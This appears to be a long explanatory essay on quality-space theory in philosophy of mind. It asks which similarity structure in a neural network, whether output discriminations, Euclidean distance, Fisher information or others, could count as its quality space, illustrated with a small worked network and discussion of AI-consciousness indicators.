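# Which similarity structure inside a neural network would count as its quality space

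## Quality spaces, and the structures inside a network that could be one

Quality-space theory is a view in the philosophy of mind about the nature of sensory qualities, such as the redness of a tomato or the sourness of a lemon. On this view, a shade of red has no nature that can be described in isolation. It is the shade it is because of its place among all the other shades, close to certain oranges and pinks, further from purple and a long way from green. These places come from tests of what a perceiver can tell apart. The result is a quality space, an ordering of the properties a system can tell apart in which nearer properties are harder to distinguish.

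The philosopher David Rosenthal is the theory's best-known defender, and color is its standard example. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, extended it to smell and gave a compact outline of the general theory. Because the method relies on behavior, one could try it on a bee or an artificial neural network as well as on people. Researchers can read every number inside a network, but those numbers give many orderings of its inputs by similarity, and the orderings disagree. Two photographs can be close together by one measure and far apart by another, and it is not obvious which measure, if any, gives the network's quality space.

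### Building a space out of small differences

The method is much older than the theory. Wiese (2018), in *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness*, traces it to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics. Fechner accepted that nobody can measure the intensity of a sensation directly. An experimenter can, however, measure how much a light must brighten before the observer notices a change, and use that amount as a unit.

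Suppose an observer judges, over many trials, whether pairs of colored patches differ. She discriminates two patches if she responds to them differently more reliably than chance. The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change she detects at a fixed success rate, commonly 75 percent. Her success rate rises gradually as the change grows, with no sharp boundary between seeing and not seeing a difference, so the experimenter chooses which rate counts as noticeable.

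If patches are laid in a row from orange to red, each one JND from the one before, the number of steps gives a distance between the two colors. This distance need not follow the physics of the light, because equal stretches of the spectrum can take different numbers of steps to cross, with more steps where the observer discriminates more finely. Counting steps over long stretches also assumes that small differences add up to large ones, which a JND experiment does not by itself establish.

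Counting JNDs also shows how many dimensions the space needs. Take an orange patch, a second patch one JND redder, and a third, slightly paler, that is one JND from both. The three can't lie on a straight line, because the patches at the two ends would be two JNDs apart. They form a triangle, which needs a plane. A fourth patch one JND from each of the three needs a third dimension. Human color discriminations fit into three dimensions, which turn out to correspond to hue, saturation (how vivid a color is) and brightness. Young and colleagues describe the dimensions as emerging from the tests as they are needed, so they don't have to be assumed at the start.

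One problem is that indiscriminability is not transitive. If one patch looks the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, the first and third may still look different, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer can notice only wavelength differences of 2 nanometers or more, and sees lights of 580, 581.5 and 583 nanometers. She cannot tell 580 from 581.5, or 581.5 from 583, because each pair differs by only 1.5 nanometers. She can tell 580 from 583, because they differ by 3.

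In Wiese's formal terms, looking the same is a reflexive and symmetric relation (every color matches itself, and matching runs both ways) but need not be a transitive one. Colors therefore can't be sorted into groups that look alike, because small enough steps would put the whole spectrum in one group. The usual solution is to compare what each light matches. The 581.5 light matches the 583 light and the 580 light does not, so the lights at 580 and 581.5 have different positions, even though they look the same when compared directly. A color's position then depends on how it compares with all the other colors, which suits a theory on which qualities are relational.

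Young and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the reverse case, a row in which neighbors differ noticeably but the two ends do not. This also happens, and is less mysterious. For example, two different mixtures of light can look identical to each other while both look different from a third.

### From the colors to the states

So far the space orders properties of things, the colors of patches. Rosenthal's distinctive step is to extend it to the perceiver's mind. To discriminate two colors, he reasons, a creature must be able to be in two different types of perceptual state, one for each color, and these states must differ in some psychological respect. When the seeing is conscious, we call the difference between seeing red and seeing orange a difference in qualitative character. Rosenthal therefore identifies mental qualities with whatever properties of perceptual states enable the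 discriminations. Since the states must differ wherever the perceiver can tell the stimuli apart, the space of colors also serves as the space of mental color qualities.

Young and colleagues say explicitly that the second map is extrapolated from the first, as an inference to the best explanation of how the discriminations are possible, so nobody compares the two maps to check that they agree.

On this account, neither the physics of the stimulus nor the mechanism of perception determines the mental qualities. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that no observer can tell apart, called metamers, occupy the same position in the quality space and so yield the same mental quality. According to the opponent-process theory of color vision, channels in the optic nerve code red against green and blue against yellow, so seeing a reddish green should be impossible. Yet some subjects reported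 seeing it when experimenters held the image of adjacent red and green stripes still on the retina. Young and colleagues conclude that the underlying mechanism does not determine which qualities there are. The evidence is verbal reports rather than discrimination tests, so it supports their conclusion a little less directly than they suggest.

If the machinery does not determine the qualities, then having a geometry is not enough to make an arrangement of numbers inside a network its quality space. Looking inside is still worthwhile, because Rosenthal's mental qualities are properties of inner states, and the order among those states is supposed to match the order of the discriminations. Researchers can inspect a network's inner states and check whether any order among them does match.

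An old objection to theories of this kind is that a map of relations gives the distances between locations but leaves out what is at them. Wiese finds the objection in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and adds that two systems can have the same similarity structure but different properties. Young and colleagues would answer that the impression that something is left out comes from introspection, which seems to present each color on its own, and that introspection has no special authority over how to classify qualities. They also argue that the known quality spaces are asymmetric, so swapping a person's reds and greens would alter some discrimination. This second argument depends on the asymmetry claim, and they concede that the detailed work remains to be done outside the well-studied cases.

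The theory does not explain what makes a state conscious, and its defenders do not claim that it does. They hold that the same qualities occur in unconscious perception. When experimenters degrade a stimulus until subjects believe they are merely guessing, the subjects still judge small differences accurately, so something in them still registers the differences. Rosenthal counts whatever registers them as a quality, though many philosophers refuse to. If he is right, a state's place in quality space cannot be what distinguishes conscious states from unconscious ones. He explains consciousness with a separate theory, on which a state is conscious when its owner is suitably aware of being in it. Wiese sees the same limit and suggests that some discriminations may be possible only consciously, though he admits this is speculative. Finding a quality space in a network would therefore leave open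 whether anything in the network is conscious.

### Layers, activations and read-outs

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units, and each unit holds one number. A unit computes its number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying a simple fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives good answers.

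A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer of a thousand units gives every picture or sentence a location in a thousand-dimensional space. Hidden layers are the layers between input and output. The read-out from a layer is the later computation that turns its activation into an output, so it includes more of the network when it starts from an earlier layer. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to its possible answers. For an image classifier the answers are labels such as "cat" or "truck", and for a language model they are all the word pieces that could come next.

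A network small enough to check by hand, called the worked network here, illustrates the vocabulary. It has one hidden layer of two units and answers "yes" or "no" to each of three stimuli, A, B and C.

| Stimulus | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0.73 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |

The activations are therefore A = (1, 1), B = (1, 9) and C = (3, 1). The read-out uses only the first unit. It takes that unit's value *h* and applies the logistic function, a standard formula that turns any number into a probability:

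P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*))

With *h* = 1 this gives 0.73, and with *h* = 3 it gives 0.95. The second unit has a weight of zero, so its value has no effect on the answer, whether it is 1 or 9. If we present each stimulus a hundred times and the network samples its answers from these probabilities, A and B will each get about 73 "yes" answers and C about 95. Someone who saw only the answers could learn to tell C from A and B but could never learn to tell A from B, although the hidden layer holds different numbers for them. Read-outs in real networks tend to depend strongly on a few directions and weakly on many, and this example deliberately exaggerates that difference.

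### The candidates

A network contains at least the following structures that group or order its inputs by likeness.

- The output distributions give an ordering in which two inputs are close when the network assigns nearly the same probabilities to its answers for both.
- Metamers, in a network as in the eye, are physically different stimuli that the system, or one layer of it, treats as the same, and they sort the inputs into groups without any degrees of likeness between the groups.
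- Fisher information is a measure of how fast a probability distribution changes, and so of how detectable a small change in its cause is.
- A pullback metric is a distance on an earlier space that one obtains by measuring the differences that small steps there make in a later space.
- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two activations.
- Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two activations lie from the origin and disregards how far out they are.
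- Rescaled distances correct for anisotropy, the spread of activations mostly along a few directions instead of evenly.
- Static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to words or word pieces before any context comes in, have one set of distances, and the context-dependent states of later layers have another.
- A probe, which is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property out of activations, yields a space with the dimensions that they trained it to find.
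- Sparse features are learned directions of which only a few are active for any input, and they could serve as the dimensions of a space.
- The neural tangent kernel counts two inputs as similar when a small training step on one greatly changes the output for the other.

Several of these candidates exist once per layer, so a network with fifty layers has fifty Euclidean distances for every pair of inputs. The candidates can also differ in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies locally, much as the tests on color might have called for two dimensions or four. Intrinsic dimension does not itself order inputs by similarity, so it is not another candidate.

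### Why the choice matters

The choice matters a great deal when assessing AI systems for consciousness. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*), Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025) proposed that researchers derive indicator properties from each of several neuroscientific theories of consciousness, then look for those properties in AI systems. An earlier, longer version of the method, from 2023, includes an indicator labelled HOT-4: "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'".

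HOT stands for higher-order theories, according to which a state is conscious only if the system in some way monitors or represents that state. HOT-4 comes from one of these theories, perceptual reality monitoring. Its advocates hold that a perception becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism marks it as a reliable signal, not noise. This doesn't explain why red looks the way it does, so they add quality-space theory. They also hold that there is no consciousness without qualities, which makes a quality space necessary for consciousness. They hypothesize that in the brain, relatively few neurons represent any one quality (sparse coding) and the code changes gradually from one quality to the next (smooth coding).

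The 2023 assessment was that AI might meet this condition relatively easily. All deep neural networks use smooth representation spaces, and engineers have familiar ways of making codes sparse. That leaves open whether networks code sparsely without such methods. The hidden layer of the worked network is already smooth, because its units can take intermediate values and the probability of "yes" varies gradually with the first unit. If HOT-4 requires no more smoothness than this, the two-unit network already meets half of the condition.

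Defenders of the indicator can fairly reply that they offered it as one necessary condition alongside several harder ones, and that a necessary condition may be easy to meet. But if every deep network meets it, it cannot help distinguish one network from another. It also departs from its source, Rosenthal's quality space, which is ordered by what the perceiver can tell apart. A layer can be smooth without its geometry reflecting that ordering.

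Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, name a specific measure. They define a functional kind of sentience, for which a machine's sensory signals must be assertoric, meaning that the machine cannot easily dismiss them, and qualitative, meaning among other things that they come in a well-defined similarity structure. Their general definition allows Euclidean distance or some other metric, but when they turn to building such a machine, they measure the similarity of two stimuli by the Euclidean distance between their activity patterns in a layer. In support, they cite work by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte in which the pairwise dissimilarities between pictures in a deep network correspond closely to those in measurements of brain activity. This is evidence that networks and brains resemble each other, but it does not show that Euclidean distance tracks what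 either of them can discriminate.

They also caution that being able to construct such a space does not mean that the machine's central processing system, the part that reasons and decides, has access to all the detail in it. This caveat bears on their own choice of measure. The second unit of the worked network, for example, contributes to the Euclidean distance between activations, but nothing later in the network uses that unit.

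Demin and colleagues describe a machine that has a signal labelled "sharp pain" but cannot tell whether that signal is more like a dull pain, an itch or the stroke of a feather. They judge that such a signal is not the kind of pain that people care about, because it has no place in a similarity structure. But a signal might be closest to dull pain by one measure of similarity and to the feather by another, and the verdict on whether the machine has anything like pain would then depend on the measure.

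The newest assessments still leave this structure unspecified. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, includes "a smooth representational space" in its description of one indicator, having a world model, but specifies no layer or distance. Its model for combining such evidence gives current language models a probability of consciousness anywhere from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the indicators and how much credence one gives to each family of theories. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range illustrates how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. How one reads "representational space" is one such assumption, and a fairly tractable one, because researchers can test a proposed space against what the network discriminates. For the worked network, the test begins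 with A and B, two stimuli that produce different activations but identical answers.

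## What a structure must do to count as the quality space

In the hidden layer of the example network, A and B lie 8 units apart although the network gives the same answer to both, while A and C lie only 2 units apart although it answers them differently. If distances in the hidden layer make up the network's quality space, then the pair it cannot discriminate is the more dissimilar one. Quality-space theory gives grounds for rejecting that result, and these grounds amount to three tests that apply to every other candidate too. The grouping and names of the tests are this reference's own, but each test follows from something that Rosenthal and his co-authors hold.

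### Match, use and rewriting

A candidate passes the match test if it agrees with the network's discriminations. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, holds that the similarity of two mental qualities depends on how many just noticeable differences (JNDs) lie between the stimuli they let a perceiver discriminate, and that there is no other measure of similarity. A structure therefore fails if it places stimuli far apart when the network cannot tell them apart, or close together when it tells them apart easily. Rosenthal also holds that each quality is the property that lets a perceiver distinguish one stimulus from its barely distinguishable neighbors. The theory is therefore strictest about fine distinctions, and a structure that separated dogs from trucks but scrambled the breeds of dog would fail.

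A candidate passes the use test if the network's discriminations depend on it. The theory identifies qualities with whatever enables a creature to distinguish stimuli, so a quality has to contribute to the distinguishing. A match between distances and discriminations is not enough to show that it does. Suppose we add a third unit to the hidden layer of the network in the worked example, and this unit copies the first but has an outgoing weight of zero. Distances along the two units match the network's answers equally well. But an experimenter could set the third unit to any value without changing an answer, so it fails the use test, while the first unit passes.

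A candidate structure passes the rewriting test if it stays the same when the network is changed in a way that alters none of its discriminations. Young and colleagues hold that qualities depend on what a creature's perceptual apparatus, "whatever it may be", lets it discriminate, and not on how the apparatus works. Two mechanisms that support exactly the same discriminations should then give the same qualities, so a candidate that differs between them reflects how the mechanisms work rather than the qualities.

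We can apply the rewriting test to the worked network by dividing all the weights that feed its second hidden unit by ten. If the unit passes positive sums on unchanged, as the most common kind does, its values for A, B and C fall from 1, 9 and 1 to 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The output doesn't depend on this unit, so every probability of "yes" stays the same. But the distance between A and B drops from 8 to 0.8 while the distance between A and C stays at 2, so A's nearest neighbor changes from C to B. Euclidean distance in the hidden layer therefore fails the rewriting test, even though the rewritten version happens to put A and B closer together, as the match test requires.

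Some candidates fail only in part. If we double the first unit's values and halve its outgoing weight, the answers again stay the same, and so does the order of the stimuli along the unit, but the gap between A and C grows from 2 to 4. This rewriting therefore counts against the claim that 2 is the distance between two of the network's qualities, but not against the claim that the unit orders the stimuli correctly.

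The use test and the rewriting test are compatible. The use test concerns inner states, and the rewriting test allows an engineer to replace them, but every version of the network must have some states that carry the discriminations. The theory requires the same order among those states in every version, whichever states they are.

### Whether qualities belong to the machinery

The rewriting test will not persuade anyone who thinks a quality belongs to the state that realizes it. According to the identity theory of mind, an experience of red is a certain type of brain state. If so, two perceivers could make all the same color discriminations through different brain states and have different qualities, and a rewriting that preserved every discrimination might still change the qualities.

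Some evidence seems to favor this view. *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing* is a commentary on the philosopher Riccardo Manzotti's rival proposal that experiences are identical with features of external objects. It cites results from several senses suggesting that differences between types of experience track neural responses rather than the physical make-up of the stimuli. It also argues that if we leave out the brain's contribution, we have no serious explanation of why some experiences resemble each other.

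This is a good argument against Manzotti, but quality-space theorists already agree that the physical properties of the stimulus do not determine the quality. The results do not separate the neural state from its role in discrimination, because neural responses also govern what a perceiver can tell apart. Separating them would require two perceivers who make the same discriminations by different means, and a way to learn about their qualities without relying on their behavior. Rosenthal denies that there is such a way, arguing that our only access to mental qualities is through subjective reports and the role those qualities play in perceiving.

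Rosenthal accepts that if a quality space had an axis of symmetry, with the relations on one side exactly mirroring those on the other, it would represent the qualities on the two sides as identical and in effect fold over on itself. He can say that this does not happen with human color, since he takes the known spaces to be asymmetric. But a small artificial network might easily have a symmetrical space, and the theory would then have to count each mirrored pair of qualities as one. Philosophers who think that a swap of qualities could go undetected will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

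Someone may hold that qualities belong to the realizing states, but they then give up the question of which similarity structure is the quality space, because no similarity structure would fix the qualities. The rewriting test applies to candidates for a space defined by discrimination, so it matters only to someone who accepts that definition.

In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) look for qualities in neural activity, but they expect many different neural states to go with the same experience, because neurons die and connections change while people go on seeing colors as before.

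### Paßler and Doerig's argument

The fullest case for something like the use test comes from work on the brain. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, examine the view that relations among neural states mirror relations among experiences, so that the states for blue and purple are more alike than those for blue and orange. They argue from three premises that mirroring is not enough.

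1. There is a structural mapping between neural structures and the structure of experience. This is the assumption that defines the view, and they grant it for the sake of argument.
2. Under standard conditions, the structure that researchers get from people's similarity ratings is systematically related to the structure of experience. Nobody can measure experience directly, so researchers have to assume this. It can fail in particular cases, as when a subject lies or is unable to respond.
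3. The mapping in premise 1 can account for the relation in premise 2 only if the neural structures that mirror experience also influence behavior in a structure-preserving way.

They conclude that for the view to be empirically relevant, the neural structures that mirror experience must shape behavior in a way that preserves the relations within those structures.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which one could dispute. A sensory area could feed two later areas, one that mirrors experience and one that produces the ratings. The ratings would then track experience through a common cause, even though the mirroring area had no effect on them. Paßler and Doerig answer that an experimenter could rearrange the mirroring area in such a brain without changing any rating, so the ratings would no longer be evidence about it. That seems right, but it shows what a testable theory must assume,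 not how brains must be built, which is why the conclusion needs the phrase "empirically relevant".

Quality-space theory leads more directly to a similar requirement. Rosenthal identifies qualities by the discriminations they make possible, so a structure that doesn't affect those discriminations is excluded by definition. This is an advantage for artificial networks, because it doesn't require assuming that the network has experiences that its answers reflect.

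Paßler and Doerig then set four criteria, which draw heavily on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's work on representation.

- **Sensitivity.** Changes in the structure must make some difference to downstream processing, meaning whatever the system computes later from that structure. The physical positions of neurons fail. If a surgeon could move a neuron and keep all its connections, the rest of the brain would carry on as before. The order in which a programmer numbers the units of a layer fails for the same reason.
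- **Organization.** The difference must be systematic, with small changes having small effects and large changes large ones. Paul Revere's signal, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea, is not organized in this sense, because nothing about the number two resembles the sea. A lantern that shone brighter for a larger army would be.
- **Exploitation.** Downstream processes must actually use the relations among the states. It is not enough that a researcher can read those relations out of the activity.
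- **Contextualization.** What a structure is about depends on the computation around it. Color can be laid out on two opposed axes, red against green and blue against yellow, and so can emotion, pleasant against unpleasant and calm against aroused. The two spaces might have the same shape, and only their connections would settle which one concerned color. Paßler and Doerig add that two such neural populations could swap jobs if someone rewired them suitably, which is close to the idea behind the rewriting test.

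Exploitation in Paßler and Doerig's sense is stricter than the use test. A honeybee returning to the hive dances to show where nectar is, with more wiggles for a greater distance. The dances form an orderly series, and other bees respond differently to different dances. But Paßler and Doerig, following Shea, deny that the bees exploit the relations among the dances, because a bee responds to each dance separately and never compares two of them to work out how far apart the flowers are.

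Like the bees, the network in the worked example takes one stimulus at a time and never compares A with C, so under the strict criterion not even its first unit would count. But quality-space theory defines its space by discrimination, and responding differently to two stimuli is enough to discriminate between them. Rosenthal's test for animals that cannot speak is to train them to respond differently to different stimuli. The use test therefore requires the network's different responses to depend on differences within the candidate structure, but it does not require the network to compare its own states.

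### A read-out that flattens a color map

Paßler and Doerig's best example concerns a color map, a group of neurons tuned to different colors whose responses overlap, so that similar colors produce similar patterns of activity. Suppose that the next stage is a winner-take-all read-out, which keeps the strongest signal and silences the rest. With invented numbers for three units, it works like this:

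| Color shown | Red, orange and blue units | After the read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10, 6, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Orange | 6, 10, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | 1, 1, 10 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the map, orange is 5.7 units from red and 13.7 from blue, roughly as expected of a color space. After the read-out, every pair of colors is 1.4 units apart, so orange is no closer to red than to blue. A scientist who recorded from the map would find a color space in it, but no later part of the system would use its distances. Paßler and Doerig note that color researchers have proposed a strategy of this kind for the brain, so the possibility is not far-fetched.

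The read-out also merges shades. A reddish orange that produced the pattern 7, 9, 1 would come out as 0, 1, 0, the same as pure orange. The map separates two shades that the system as a whole cannot distinguish, so distances in the map fail the match test as well.

If random variation with a standard deviation of 2 is added to each unit before the read-out picks the strongest, an orange patch will come out as red about 8 times in 100 and as blue less than once in 1,000. A perceiver built like this would confuse orange with red far more often than with blue, so its errors would reflect the similarities in the map even though the read-out discards them on every trial. A space defined by discriminability can therefore survive the read-out if noise enters before it. Paßler and Doerig's claim that a winner-take-all read-out would completely eliminate the information about similarity is true of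 the signal passed on when there is no noise. Most trained artificial networks compute the same activations each time they receive the same input, so in those the read-out would be as destructive as Paßler and Doerig say.

### Correspondence as a criterion

The alternative is to look for the structure inside the system that best fits the space measured from outside. Fink and colleagues propose a "structural similarity constraint", according to which neural activity must preserve the structure of a family of experiences to count as its proper neural correlate. They define this preservation using a homomorphism, a mapping from one set of items to another such that whenever a relation holds among items in the first set, the corresponding relation holds among the items they are mapped to. The mapping may send several neural states to one experience.

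Even this constraint rules out Euclidean distance in the hidden layer of the worked network. A and B must map to the same position, since no answer separates them, and C must map to a different one. In the hidden layer, A is closer to C than to B, at a distance of 2 rather than 8. If the mapping preserved the relation "closer to one item than to another", A's position would have to be closer to C's position than to itself, which is impossible.

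The favorite example on this side is a 2009 brain-imaging experiment by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, which Kob (2023) describes in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*. People viewed eight evenly spaced colors of equal brightness and saturation. When researchers reduce the resulting activity patterns in the visual area V4 to their main dimensions, the patterns form something like a color circle. Researchers can also decode which color a person is looking at from V1, an earlier area, but the hues there do not lie in the order in which people experience them. Kob concludes that V4, but not V1, is a candidate for the neural correlate of color experience.

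Paßler and Doerig take this to mean that the region with the best fit is probably the correlate. That goes a little beyond Fink and colleagues, who state only a necessary condition. A necessary condition can rule out V1 without establishing that V4 is the correlate. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* likewise treats a match in content as necessary for a neural system to be the basis of an experience.

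Correspondence is a weak way to choose among candidate structures. Several regions in Brouwer and Heeger's data correspond to the color space to some degree, and areas just before or after the true basis of an experience can show the same correlations. Paßler and Doerig therefore accept degree of fit only as a "soft criterion". Kob, who defends the structural approach, grants that structural similarity is "a fairly unconstrained relation" and that its connection to neural processing needs to be explained. The problem is worse in an artificial network, where a researcher with fifty layers and five measures of distance has 250 structures to try. With only a handful of stimuli, one of them may fit very well by chance.

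Still, neuroscientists have a practical reason to rely on correspondence, because they can seldom alter the activity pattern in one region of a human brain and observe the effects. Researchers studying an artificial network can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the computation. They therefore have much less reason to stop at correspondence, and it is reasonable to require that a candidate pass the use test too.

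### Quality spaces in theories of consciousness

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a system has to do anything with its quality space beyond discriminating. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) compares their answers. Fleming and Shea use "quality space" to mean the similarities that a subject experiences, which is narrower than Rosenthal's notion because he allows unconscious qualities.

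They distinguish two ways in which the space could enter into experience. We may experience only relations between qualities that are present, such as the contrast between a red patch and an orange one beside it. They compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, whose level falls within a range of possible levels without representing the others. Or the whole space may affect each experience, as the blue dot on a phone's map shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the map. In that case, removing a distant region of the space would change what red is like, even if the neural pattern for red stayed the same.

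Localist theories hold that activity in sensory areas suffices for consciousness. On these theories, the quality space is the arrangement of activity patterns in those areas, and either version works. Other theories require a further process. Fleming and Shea call such a theory "full-content" if a later stage must represent the sensory information again. They put Rosenthal's higher-order theory in this group, along with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts perceptual content widely. Full-content theories have trouble with the whole-space version because the later stage would have to reproduce the entire structure. "Lean" theories avoid this problem because the later process only lets sensory states through or makes them available, without copying them.

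The full-content theories predict that any part of the similarity structure in the sensory areas that is missing from the later representation will contribute nothing to experience, though it may still affect behavior. Such a structure could pass all three tests, including the use test, and be, in Rosenthal's terms, a space of unconscious qualities.

Hakwan Lau and his colleagues, whose theory of perceptual reality monitoring is the basis for the HOT-4 indicator, take a position between the full-content and lean positions. As Fleming and Shea explain it, a monitoring mechanism keeps something like an index of the sensory states, and similarities among the index entries amount to implicit knowledge of how the states are related. What an experience is like depends on similarities within the index, not on those among the sensory states. On this view, the worked network lacks what matters for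 experience because no part of it tracks how its states resemble one another. It can still have a quality space in Rosenthal's sense, because it responds differently to A and C.

Paßler and Doerig object to both localist and full-content theories. They argue that neither the shape of an activation space nor copying that space elsewhere determines whether its axes stand for colors or emotions. They do not apply this objection to lean theories.

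### Why human similarity judgments are not the standard

Researchers often compare a network's internal similarities with people's judgments, for example by asking whether pictures that people rate as alike have similar activations. This is a sensible test of whether a network resembles us, but it does not identify the network's own quality space, because a quality space belongs to a particular perceiver. Rosenthal says that testing for JNDs is fundamentally done one individual at a time, and expects people to differ slightly from each other and from themselves at other times. Fink and colleagues hold that each color depends on its relations to all the others, and conclude that people with red–green color blindness experience every color differently from other people, not just red and green. We would not correct a color-blind person's space by consulting someone with typical vision, and there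 is at least as much reason to treat a network whose inputs and training differ from ours as having its own space.

Similarity judgments are also the wrong kind of data for defining the space. Rosenthal points out that we have no clear idea what relative similarity amounts to in general. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. He also cites experiments in which people matched colors more slowly and less accurately when asked to attend to how the colors appeared to them than when asked to match the objects themselves. He accepts similarity ratings as a shortcut, because a statistical method called multidimensional scaling can turn them into a useful map in a reasonable time, but he does not think they define the space.

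Suppose A, B and C are photographs, and people find A and C nearly identical and B completely different. Euclidean distance in the original hidden layer would match their judgments, since A and C are 2 apart and A and B are 8 apart. The network's answers would not match them, because they separate C from the other two but cannot separate A from B. Anyone who took human judgment as the standard would choose the Euclidean distances, and would attribute to the network a difference between A and B that its answers cannot show.

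## What a network's outputs can tell apart

On the most literal reading of quality-space theory, a network's quality space would be the set of discriminations it makes in its outputs. Two inputs are far apart in this space if someone who sees only the network's answers can easily tell which input produced which answer, and close together if she can barely do so.

This candidate passes two of the three tests without any experiment. It agrees with the network's discriminations because it consists of them, and rewriting the network without changing those discriminations leaves the candidate unchanged. The use test fits it badly because that test concerns inner states, and answers are only products of those states. The outputs can therefore determine the order that an inner structure should have, but a structure inside the network still has to have that order. Before the outputs can determine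 it, someone has to decide how large a difference between two answers must be to count.

### Without noise, every difference counts

A person's responses to the same color patch vary from trial to trial, so she can't reliably detect a small enough change. Most trained networks have no such noise. If two inputs lead to probabilities of 0.7310 and 0.7311, anyone who can read the probabilities can tell the inputs apart on every trial, as easily as if the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9. All differences are then equally noticeable, so there are no just noticeable differences (JNDs) from which to build distances.

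In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual kind of language model almost never blurs different inputs together, even though several of its operations lose information when taken alone. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns a prompt (the text it receives) into a list of numbers at the last word piece, and predicts the next piece from that list. They prove that, with probability one, different prompts give different lists.

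The proof fixes two prompts and treats the distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. Because the components of a transformer are smooth enough, this distance must be zero either for every choice of weights or only on a set of choices with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Training begins from random weights, which have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot move them into it. The theorem does not cover image inputs, and an engineer could still make two prompts produce the same final state, for instance by giving two words the same vector.

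Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found none whose final states matched to within a millionth. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended each word piece in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and checked more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no matches.

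Two inner states can differ even when the read-out gives them the same output, as it does for A and B in the worked network. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions, with the caveat that real models store numbers at finite precision. Taken literally, the extension means that a language model discriminates between any two prompts, even ones that differ only by a comma. These discriminations make a poor quality space because they show that inputs differ but not which differences are small.

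The worked network avoids this only because its second unit has a weight of exactly zero, which almost never happens when the starting weights are random. If the weight were 0.001, the probability of "yes" would be 0.7313 for A and 0.7328 for B. An observer who could read these probabilities would never confuse the two stimuli, but one who saw only sampled answers would need about 72,000 answers to each stimulus to tell them apart 75 percent of the time.

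### Where a limit could come from

Young and colleagues hold that JNDs depend on how each individual performs under optimal conditions. This works for people, who remain a little noisy even then. For a network, optimal conditions mean no noise and an observer who reads every decimal place, so any difference in output can be detected and the problem returns. The limit on what can be told apart has to come from a choice about how the network's answers reach the observer.

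The most natural choice is to sample, since chatbots commonly pick each word piece at random according to the output distribution. If an observer receives one answer to A and one to C and has to say which is which, her best strategy is to guess that a lone "yes" came from C, and to toss a coin if the answers agree. She is right in the 26 percent of cases where C gets "yes" and A gets "no", wrong in the 3 percent where the reverse happens, and right half the time in the remaining 71 percent, for a total of 61 percent. With more answers to each stimulus, she guesses that the one with more "yes" answers is C.

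| What the observer gets | Success at telling A from C | Success at telling A from B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact probabilities | 100% | 50% |
| One sampled answer from each | 61% | 50% |
| Three sampled answers from each | 75% | 50% |
| Ten sampled answers from each | 92% | 50% |
| The likelier answer, every time | 50% | 50% |

The observer's success at telling A from B stays at 50 percent however many answers she draws, because both are equally likely to get a "yes". With three answers from each, C is about one JND from A. With one answer from each, she can't reach the 75 percent criterion for any stimulus that gets more "yes" answers than A. A already gets "yes" 73 percent of the time, so her success can't rise above 63 percent.

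The last row of the table applies when the network always gives its likelier answer, as many evaluations require. All three stimuli then produce "yes", and the quality space shrinks to a point. A different decision rule, such as answering "yes" only when its probability exceeds 0.9, would separate C from the other two perfectly. Lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the network's scores before they become probabilities, has a smaller effect. Going from 1 to 0.5 reduces the observer's success with one answer each from 61 to 56 percent. Whoever runs the network chooses these settings, so on this definition two companies could run the same weights and have systems with different quality spaces. A defender of the theory can accept that, but then the space belongs to the network together with its settings.

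The number of answers collected per stimulus can change which pair of stimuli is closer, as well as the scale of the distances. Suppose one pair draws "yes" 50 and 52 percent of the time, and another pair 99 and 99.99 percent. With a single answer from each stimulus, the first pair is marginally easier to tell apart, at 51 percent correct against 50.5. With a thousand answers from each, an observer separates the first pair only about 81 percent of the time but the second almost every time, because "no" is about a hundred times more common for one of its members. A report of this kind of space therefore needs to include the number of answers. When the differences between stimuli are small and there are many answers, a single quantity, Fisher information, governs the success rate, which is one reason to prefer it.

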